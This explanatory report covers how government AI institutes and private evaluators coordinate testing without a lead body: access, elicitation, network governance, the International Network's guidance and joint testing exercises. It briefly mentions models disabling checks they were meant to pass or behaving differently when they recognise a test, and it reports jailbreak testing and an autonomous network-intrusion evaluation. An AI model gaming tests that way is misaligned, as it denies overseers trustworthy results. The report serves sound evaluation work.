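# How AI evaluation bodies and safety institutes coordinate when none of them leads

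## Who tests advanced AI, and what it means that nobody leads

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold against misuse. Nobody can reliably work out a model's abilities from its design, so developers need to test it. Outsiders also need evaluations because developers have a stake in the results. Government institutes, private organisations, regulators and developers all run evaluations, often on the same few models. None of them can assign work to the others, so whether anyone runs a given test depends on what each body chooses to do and how much it knows about the others' choices.

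Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to mean any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They would like outsiders to examine whole companies, but most of what outside evaluators do today concerns the model itself.

### From a question to a result

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) published the results of Zero Energy, a test of whether a model working alone could break into a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The institute built a simulated network for a fictional research company with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but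 had no network login. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

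These figures are hard to interpret without the test conditions, which take up much of UK AISI's report. The models ran with their safeguards off, so the test measured their ability and not the strength of the safeguards. No human defenders watched the network. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a company with a competent security team. But better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability, and two teams that do it differently can report different results for the same model.

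The example also shows that an evaluator first needs access, which Brundage and colleagues divide into kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access adds its parameters and internal activity. A fourth kind, which they call outside-the-box, covers training data, documentation, source code and versions of the model without safeguards. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking, because the developer has published its parameters. For other models, the developer controls all access beyond what ordinary customers get. Pre-release testing needs the developer's consent unless a law requires the testing. Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, and their access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch.

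Testers are also short of time and computing power. Brundage and colleagues describe tests that seldom last more than a few weeks and often last only days, with computing budgets that are a fraction of the developer's own. Developers sometimes update a model during a test, which can invalidate the results so far, or limit the rate of queries so tightly that a long test becomes impractical.

Test material also takes a long time to make and quickly stops being useful. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. At $168, a run costs very little compared with five months of work, so much of the expense of a second opinion comes from building a second test rather than rerunning the first.

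Governments struggle to hire people with the skills to build tests. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the necessary expertise can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

### Four kinds of evaluator

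Developers test their own models first and with the fullest access. Unless the law requires otherwise, they also decide which outsiders may test an unreleased model, for how long and on what terms. But they cannot make their own results credible to people who doubt their motives, because the company judging whether a model is safe to sell also wants to sell it.

Private third-party evaluators are independent of the developer whose model they test. The best known are small and specialised. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Third-party evaluators have no power to compel developers to do anything, and they work under confidential contracts negotiated individually. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator has a reason to soften what it publishes about the current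 model if its access to the next one depends on the developer's goodwill.

Government institutes study and test advanced AI, usually without power to regulate. They can handle secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private evaluator may never see, and they report their findings directly to ministers. They have much less influence over developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. When the US government used export controls to block two Anthropic models in 2026, CAISI's own tests of the technology seem to have had little influence on the decision. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, though Transformer judges that it has more influence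 within its own government.

A regulator can demand things from developers. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Office, which can request information and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. Its powers are limited to what the Act covers and give it no say over what an evaluator in London or Washington does. The AI Office is hard to classify because it also takes part in international meetings of the institutes as the EU's equivalent of one.

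The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed perhaps a few hundred people full time to evaluate the most advanced models. They put METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at about 15 to 20. UK AISI is by far the largest single body. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority use of public supercomputers. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had planned to hold its funding at £60 million a year until 2030 (DSIT, 2025), but in October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, 2026).

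CAISI is far smaller than its British counterpart. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is about one-eighth of the British budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), or about one-sixth by Transformer's estimate, which includes a government loan. By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it did nearly all of its evaluation work under the name CAISI.

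### Why each government built its own institute

Until late 2023, companies briefed governments on the risks of their models, and governments had little means of checking what they were told. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. Britain launched its institute to do some of that testing, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon set up their own bodies. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) call this spread the "Bletchley effect" in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*.

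Some of the most important tests draw on national-security information that only authorised government staff may handle, which makes them hard to hand to a single international body, even if one might have looked more efficient. What a test reveals about a model can also be secret, or commercially valuable to the developer's rivals. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay that the OECD's AI policy site published after the Seoul summit of May 2024, describes both problems. It also describes a legal one. The bodies had different mandates, so one might hold information it could not lawfully pass to another.

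Governments also built on existing institutions. The United States put its institute in a standards agency, Singapore gave the role to a university centre, and the EU placed it within a regulator. Each choice made sense domestically, but the resulting bodies have different powers and report to different authorities. In 2024, the OECD essay suggested that countries might one day divide the work by region or theme.

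### Gaps, duplication and replication

A lead body in AI evaluation would have recognised authority to assign tests, settle methods or decide the order in which evaluators work. A coordinator convenes and organises evaluators but cannot instruct them. AI evaluation has no lead, but it does have coordinators, including the ten-member international network of government institutes and a forum that several private evaluators founded in December 2025.

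So each body picks its own work. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators choose according to how risky a system seems and how much they expect to learn from testing it, while governments lean towards risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. These rules are sensible for one organisation, but they don't ensure full coverage across all of them, and they can fail in two ways.

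One failure is a gap, meaning a risk, model, language or stage of use that no evaluator tests adequately. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had tested a Chinese model before its release. Outsiders do test Chinese models, and in July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The gap is in testing before release, when a finding could still change what the developer releases.

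The opposite failure is duplication, where a repeated test adds cost but no new information. This can happen when companies and public agencies that want to adopt the same model each try to assess it themselves. One credible outside assessment would serve them all, which is part of Brundage and colleagues' case for auditing.

Repetition is useful, though, when the second test could expose an error in the first. Such a test is a replication, and it adds information even when the results agree. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete alone with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier its estimate had been eight months, so an outside check was worth having. METR, which measures software engineering rather than hacking, had arrived at a doubling time of about 4.2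 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives both figures. METR's result is only a loose replication because the tasks differ, so the agreement is better evidence for the general pace of progress than for the hacking figure. A second team measuring hacking would have provided a stricter check.

How much a repeated test can reveal depends on what the second team does independently. Suppose another institute had borrowed the Zero Energy network and run the same models on it. It might have caught mistakes in how UK AISI ran or scored the test, but it would have inherited the misconfigured router, so matching results would not have been evidence that the network was sound. An institute that built its own network would probably have avoided that fault, but the work would have taken several months. Borrowing a setup saves work but usually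 makes the repeat less informative. A lead that simply forbade repeated tests would save money but lose some of the error-checking, so avoiding duplication is not enough on its own to justify having a lead.

### Three ways to govern a network

Other fields have faced the same problem, and public management scholars have terms for the ways of handling it. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), Provan and Kenis distinguished three ways to govern a network of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a collective goal alongside their own. The members can govern it together, with roughly equal power and no separate office. One member can act as lead organisation and coordinate all the main decisions, as a hospital may do among local health services. Finally, the members or a government can set up a separate administrative body that only runs the network and provides none of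 the services itself. This body may be a single facilitator or an office with a director, staff and a board.

Provan and Kenis argued that no form is best everywhere. They expected each to work under different conditions:

| Form of governance | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for skills at network level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared among members | Dense and widely spread | Few | High | Low |
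| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate; members monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

The last column refers to skills the network needs as a whole, such as settling conflicts, checking quality or dealing with funders. The more closely the members' tasks depend on one another, the more of these skills the network needs. Provan and Kenis thought shared governance was most likely to work with fewer than six to eight members. They based these ideas on earlier research and their own observation, much of it in health care, social services and business alliances, and offered them as propositions for others to test.

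AI evaluation does not fit neatly into any row of the table. The government institutes alone exceed the suggested limit for shared governance, even without counting private evaluators and developers. Joint work on secret material and unreleased models also requires a good deal of skill at network level. Both facts favour a separate administrative body. But trust exists mostly in pairs, between one developer and one evaluator under contract or between two governments with an agreement, and this favours a lead organisation. Provan and Kenis held that pairwise trust cannot sustain shared governance but can sustain a lead organisation, because that network consists largely of the lead's own ties with each member.

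A lead organisation needs both resources and legitimacy among its peers, and in AI evaluation these are split between different bodies. UK AISI has the most staff and money among the institutes. The United States has jurisdiction over the companies that make the strongest models, but its institute has a fraction of the British budget. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers. None of the three has an obvious claim to instruct the other two.

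That leaves shared governance by default, among more members than the theory recommends. According to Provan and Kenis, members of such networks tend to start with enthusiasm, then spend more and more of their time on meetings and joint tasks, and end up leaving most of the work to a small group.

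## The international network of government institutes

Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have coordinated their government institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members compare methods, sometimes test models together, and publish guidance for other evaluators. Each member decides for itself what to test.

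### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the EU announced a shared ambition to build a network for the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps the signatories might take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. The signatories qualified most of these steps with "may" or "where appropriate". They also said they intended to coordinate to "maximise efficiency" and "define priorities", the closest they came to dividing up the work.

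Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the launch at the same summit. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. Germany and Italy had supported the Seoul statement but did not get their own seats. Kenya joined although it had not been a party to the statement.

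The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described itself in its mission statement as a forum for technical expertise. Its members planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. For testing, they intended to develop common best practices, and they left open the possibility of joint exercises and of sharing domestic evaluation results "as appropriate". They limited all of this to what their national mandates allowed. The statement contains no voting rule, budget or duty to share results.

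The American institute became the first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024) shows that when the members arrived in San Francisco, they still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. They did arrive with three topics, one of which was synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video). Governments and philanthropies separately pledged more than $11 million for research on it, including $3.8 million from the US aid agency USAID, $3 million from the Knight Foundation and $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea. The announcement set up no common fund.

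The second topic was the testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build AI products. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a small joint test. The European Commission described the long-term aim as "complementary testing among network members", which would require some agreement about who tests what. The third topic was risk assessment, on which the EU's AI Office and the UK coordinated a joint statement. The members agreed in it that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, iterative and reproducible. Different members led different pieces of work, even under an American chair.

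### How the Network takes decisions

None of the Network's founding documents includes a decision procedure, so the best evidence of how it makes decisions is a dispute over its name. By mid-2025 the British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one, renamed CAISI, had replaced it with "Standards and Innovation". The directors met in Vancouver that July. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of nine members at the meeting, including the United States but not Kenya. According to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair of International AISI*, the Americans proposed replacing "Safety" in the Network's name with "Standards", the British proposed "Security", and Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name.

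The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that the proposal failed because some members opposed it. The members postponed the question until their December meeting in San Diego. They appear to have decided by consensus, since three members with smaller institutes and jurisdiction over fewer leading developers were able to delay a change that both the country with the largest institute and the country with jurisdiction over most of the leading developers wanted.

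In San Diego the members agreed on a name that included neither "Standards" nor "Security" and dropped "Safety" and "Institutes". In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the UK government attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain what had persuaded the three objectors. The new name describes a narrower job. In 2024 the members wanted a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them, whereas "measurement, evaluation and science" covers only finding out what models do. The narrower job is probably easier to agree on for governments that differ about how dangerous AI is.

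### What the coordinator may do

The leadership changed at the same time. THE AI reported that the Vancouver meeting had elected Oliver Ilott, then director of UK AISI, as the next chair. The South Korean director told Yoo that the UK would take over leadership from the United States after November. But in December the UK government announced a different title, "Network Coordinator", which the UK held as a country. By then UK AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont.

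The official texts give the coordinator modest functions. In December the UK government described the role as "helping shape" work on rigorous measurement, and Beaumont spoke of supporting partners as they develop practical tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) contains the most specific task, a commitment by the institute to lead the drafting of detailed best-practice documents that year. None of these texts lets the UK assign a test, settle a disagreement over methods, decide which institute examines a model first, or commit another member to anything.

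The UK is therefore a coordinator and not a lead, even though its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "lead from the front". It is also not the kind of separate administrative body that Provan and Kenis describe, because it carries out evaluations itself and has its own views on how to do them. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argued for a central secretariat that would align research agendas, standardise evaluations, manage the admission of members and secure funding. The UK's announced role overlaps with this proposal on shared guidance but does not include responsibility for funding or membership.

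Whoever writes the first draft of a text still has some influence, because they choose much of its content. Both Britain and the United States have had this influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stresses that CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and that the consensus reached there reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated testing.

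### The consensus of February 2026

The members published the results of their San Diego meeting in February 2026 as eight points of agreement and five open questions. Much of the agreement concerns reporting. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and describe each test separately. Evaluators should also state the main findings in language a non-specialist can follow.

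The other points concern how evaluators run the tests. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and match their elicitation to that choice. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts, and estimate the uncertainty in their figures. The members also agreed that evaluators should consider several languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in one setting may fail in another.

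Few professional evaluators would dispute any of this. Its practical use is that a government new to the field, or a private firm selling its first evaluations, has a list that ten public bodies have endorsed. The harder matters went into the open questions:

- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they cannot do everything?
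- Which information should they share, and which should they hold back?
- How flexible should templates for evaluation reports be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not only the models inside them?

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for its next technical meeting, held in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference. The document is written for third-party evaluators. In an automated evaluation, software grades the model's answers, and that software is often another language model. The members chose this kind of evaluation because new evaluators are likely to start with it.

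The members also kept the scope narrow. The guidance is for evaluators using an existing test, and it does not cover how to build one or interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person complete a task, and tests of agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. UK AISI's Zero Energy exercise would be excluded for two reasons, since the institute built the test itself and the models acted as agents. The members note that much of the advice still applies to agents, but they refer readers to other sources for problems specific to agents.

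**Objectives.** An evaluator should first establish the test's purpose, then define what it will measure, and then check that the chosen questions measure it. The members have in mind definitions like "ability to answer graduate-level science questions", because these limit what the evaluator can later claim. The evaluator then surveys public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions. A benchmark is little help in comparing models that all score near the top, and its scores may mislead if a developer trained a model on the questions. The members also recommend a human baseline where one is relevant, since without it a score of 10% could be impressive or poor.

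**Comparability.** The members distinguish between how evaluators score answers and how they obtain them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders for every model in a comparison, but they can vary the prompts and settings. If the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, giving all of them a prompt that suits only one will understate what the others can do. Because prompts and settings can vary, a reader who compares two evaluators' scores for a model needs full details of those each evaluator used.

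**Elicitation.** An evaluator can underestimate a model by testing it under poor settings, or overestimate it by adjusting the prompts to fit the particular test questions. To guard against overestimation, the members recommend splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on a few questions, perhaps two to five, then tunes prompts and settings on about 70–80% of the total. The reported score comes from the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluator should not look at until tuning is finished. The members call failure to keep the sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

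On a small benchmark, this protection makes the final score less precise. With 100 questions, the final score might be based on only 25. A model that answered 20 of those correctly would score 80%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval would run from about 61% to 91%, which is too wide to rank it against a model with a similar score. The members acknowledge that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

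The number of attempts can change a score just as much. Some evaluations use "pass@k" scoring, which gives credit if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score about 67% with five attempts. Either figure could be appropriate, since an attacker may be able to retry and a hospital may not. The members ask evaluators to report how they combined attempts, how much reasoning effort they allowed, which company hosted the model, and whether its safeguards were on.

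Evaluators should begin with small trial runs to find faults before the expensive work starts. They should record all of the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's decisions, and the exact versions of the model and test code. The members recommend established software such as Inspect, from UK AISI, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Using the same software also makes it easier for evaluators to rerun each other's tests.

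Reading the records matters because a score can be wrong for reasons that are not visible in the score. A model may find the answers online, disable a check it was supposed to pass, or behave differently because it recognises a test. The hosting company may also be running a degraded version of the model. To detect a degraded version, the members suggest using the small exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and investigating any large discrepancy. This is a sensible way to catch a broken setup, but with two to five questions it can catch only gross errors. An evaluator whose purpose is to check the developer also risks mistaking a real disagreement for a fault of its own and adjusting its setup until the disagreement disappears.

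The document is not binding. Its recommendations use the word "should" and address third-party evaluators, so the institutes did not commit to following them. No member agreed to accept another's results or to report on its own compliance. Any effect will depend on whether evaluators adopt the practices and whether the businesses and governments that use evaluations come to expect them.

The sources of the advice also show that a member with tested methods can shape the Network's common guidance without any authority over the others. The members rely throughout on CAISI's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. They add UK AISI's protocol for elicitation, a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications and a joint paper by British and American staff on reading test records.

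### Sharing out the open questions

Three members published papers on the open questions at the time of the Seoul meeting, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about disclosure, and France about priorities. The Canadian paper names a fourth contributor, the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, and refers readers to that unit on which risks to test for. This suggests the EU took the question about risk models. The Canadian paper has only a few lines on the remaining question, report templates, and supports using them as long as they stay flexible.

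The published accounts do not record whether the UK assigned these topics or the members volunteered. A coordinator cannot give instructions, so each author must at least have agreed to its topic. Singapore may well have volunteered, because its topic matches work it was already doing, including its starter kit and a programme for testing AI applications in real businesses.

#### Singapore on whole systems

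People use applications built on models, and the application changes the risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. A general model might invent a historical fact, while the chatbot might invent a refund policy. A more autonomous version might pay the wrong refund or report a refund it never paid.

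The institute therefore recommends starting with how the system could fail and how much harm each failure would do. Evaluators should then access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but in an isolated environment so that the test cannot affect live services. They should score both the outcome and the steps that led to it. For an agent with a fixed workflow, it makes sense to check that it used its tools in the right order. An agent that is free to choose its own route may do something unexpected and still succeed, so evaluators should check milestones instead, such as whether it updated the right file.

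Such tests have no universal pass mark. Singapore's approach is to name some failures as unacceptable however well the system does overall, and to judge the rest against an earlier version, a similar system or a human doing the same job. The institute acknowledges that the results are hard to compare across deployments. This is a problem for a network that wants comparable results, because tailoring a test more closely to one hospital or bank makes it less informative about others.

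#### Canada on disclosure

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) recommends openness by default. Evaluators should publish a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer. They should nearly always give a confidence interval. In the paper's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

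The exceptions are test questions that contain dangerous information about weapons or cyberattacks, ways to get around safeguards, and questions that would lose their value if developers trained models on them. The department recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public might learn how an evaluator built and checked a dangerous dataset without seeing its contents. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more detail under suitable controls, and developers could receive what they need to fix a weakness.

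The department suggests that government institutes could receive details of successful attacks on safeguards, and that impartial bodies such as the Network's members are well placed to keep secret test sets. Secrecy protects a test from contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to replicate. If several institutes held the same secret questions, they could check one another's results without publishing the questions. The Canadian paper does not set out such an arrangement, however, and the mission statement does not oblige anyone to join one.

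#### France on priorities

The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) made recommendations for evaluators who lack the time, computing power, access or expertise to do everything. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the first is to identify the decision that a test will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change it. INESIA also recommends that evaluators start with light tests, go deeper only where those find something, and state what they left out.

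This is good advice for an evaluator with one budget. In the Network, however, ten institutes could each follow it and all choose the same test. The French answer would help each institute avoid wasteful work of its own, but the institutes would still have to talk to each other to avoid duplication.

### Is the coordination only nominal?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the Network's coordinating function is "increasingly nominal", because the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing and both it and the UK refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The argument is part of an assessment of UK AISI, one of six cases in which Rost rates arrangements for governing AI. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are a single analyst's judgement.

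The United States does not appear to have withdrawn from the Network as a whole. It was present in Vancouver five months after the Paris summit. The Network also published a third joint test then, which the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December and supplied much of the material for the consensus. In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would continue to take part in discussions, including those at the India AI Impact Summit, and the Network still listed the United States as a member in July.

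NIST said openly that CAISI takes part to promote American interests and values. A member can promote its own interests and values at a meeting on methods without giving up any control over its testing programme. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing research, so its earlier activity is weak evidence of how much it will contribute.

Rost's criticism applies more strongly to the division of work. At the launch, NIST presented the Network as a way to "minimize duplication of resources", and the European Commission hoped for complementary testing. The documents of February and July 2026 assign no model, risk or language to any member. The Network has instead coordinated the writing of guidance, where a member loses little by agreeing. It next plans to produce more guidance on common problems in evaluation, particularly on agents, which would at least fill the largest gap in the July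 document.

### Agreements between pairs of members

Members that want closer cooperation often work in pairs. Singapore and South Korea, for example, ran their own test of AI agents, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute cites as a model for building realistic test environments.

In May 2026 the UK and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding between UK AISI and Australia's new AI Safety Institute. Australia had been a founding member of the Network before this institute existed. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* (2026) reports that the two institutes plan to share what they learn about AI capabilities, jointly research how to measure and manage risks, and develop best practice for testing. They will also exchange staff. These exchanges may help a new institute more than written guidance, since much of the skill in elicitation and in reading test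 records comes from working alongside experienced people.

UK AISI already had similar agreements with bodies in other major economies, and some of those agreements grew out of contacts made through the Network. Like the Network, the Australian agreement as announced does not let either side assign tests to the other. Two institutes that exchange staff and plan research together can still agree on how to divide work far more easily than ten can. But the agreement covers only those two, and the other eight members may not know what the pair has decided to leave out.

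## Three joint testing exercises, 2024 to 2025

Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network held three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes planned and ran tests together on the same models. Most of the models were open-weight, so the institutes could test them without asking a developer. The institutes wanted to find out why competent teams get different results from the same model and how to divide the work of testing, not to decide whether any model was safe to release. The models and their scores are now well out of date, but the lessons about method still apply.

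### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, before the Network's opening meeting in San Francisco. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B, and their technical staff met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the three public benchmarks they used. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that its passages do not answer, which catches models that make up answers. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes knew that strong models already scored near the maximum on the first two, but this did not matter because they were studying the testing process.

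The three teams appeared to use the same method on GSM8K. Each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

To find out why, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to two settings. One was the limit on output length, which can stop the model before it reaches an answer. The other was the parsing code, which extracts the final answer from the model's text and can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. After the teams corrected both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost identical to the American score.

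The replication worked. A score of 89.9% is plausible for a model of that generation, so a team working alone would have had little reason to question it. The check also took little effort, because the benchmark already existed and each team only had to run it.

The scores on SQuAD2.0 differed for another reason. The teams chose different prompts on purpose, to see how much the choice would matter:

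| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall *R* (how much of the correct answer the model gives), or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The American team spent extra time improving its prompts and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team on the same model.

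Neither team had made a mistake. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American figure to the model's best performance. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the comparison cannot show which change helped more. The teams concluded that a range of scores across several prompting strategies describes a model better than a single score.

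Only the American institute ran MMMLU. It found that the model did much better in English than in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given the model examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may have lowered its scores in the others. After discussing the results, the members agreed that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and language became the subject of the next exercise.

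### Ten languages in February 2025

The members presented their second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led one strand, on whether safeguards hold in different languages, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity.

For the first strand, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

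Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot. A third model judged each response. People at the institutes who knew the language separately judged the same responses, using an annotation guide that Singapore wrote. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, to see whether running the models on different systems changed the results.

The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of responses that human annotators considered safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English, but none by more than about 10 to 15%. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy,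 both models did worse in English than in their best non-English language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%.

The jailbreaking figures need some caution. The testers put the model's standing instructions and the attack into a single message, so it was less clear which instructions the model should obey. A real application would normally keep them apart. The reported results also come from one run per language, although the testers had repeated the English and Japanese runs and found them consistent.

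#### When the automated judge disagreed

The automated judgements looked fairly similar across languages until people checked them. In six of the ten languages, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses:

| Language | Disagreement between judge model and humans |
|---|---|
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
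| Telugu | 15.0% |

Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge model accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the test.

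A high disagreement rate does not always mean the judge model was wrong, because most languages had few annotators and one strict annotator could raise the rate. The prompts also differed between languages. Cantonese had no jailbreaking prompts, the type that caused the most disagreement in the other languages except English. The ranking of languages is therefore less reliable than the general finding that an institute cannot assume a judge model works equally well in every language.

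Annotators also used local knowledge to find faults in the test itself. Canada's annotators, who covered Cantonese, noticed that one prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Copyright in Eliot's work expired in Canada in 2016, so a request that might break the law elsewhere was harmless there. An accurate translation could not have fixed this. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, giving annotators clearer rules for borderline cases, and testing the judge model with different prompts before relying on it.

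#### The cybersecurity strand

The British institute tested Mistral Large's hacking ability on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 tasks, and on an unpublished French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea translated test material into their languages. The British institute gave the model ten attempts at each item, which came to 800 on Cybench, across English and Korean, and 130,000 on the French benchmark. Other members then read the records, and the United States contributed to the analysis.

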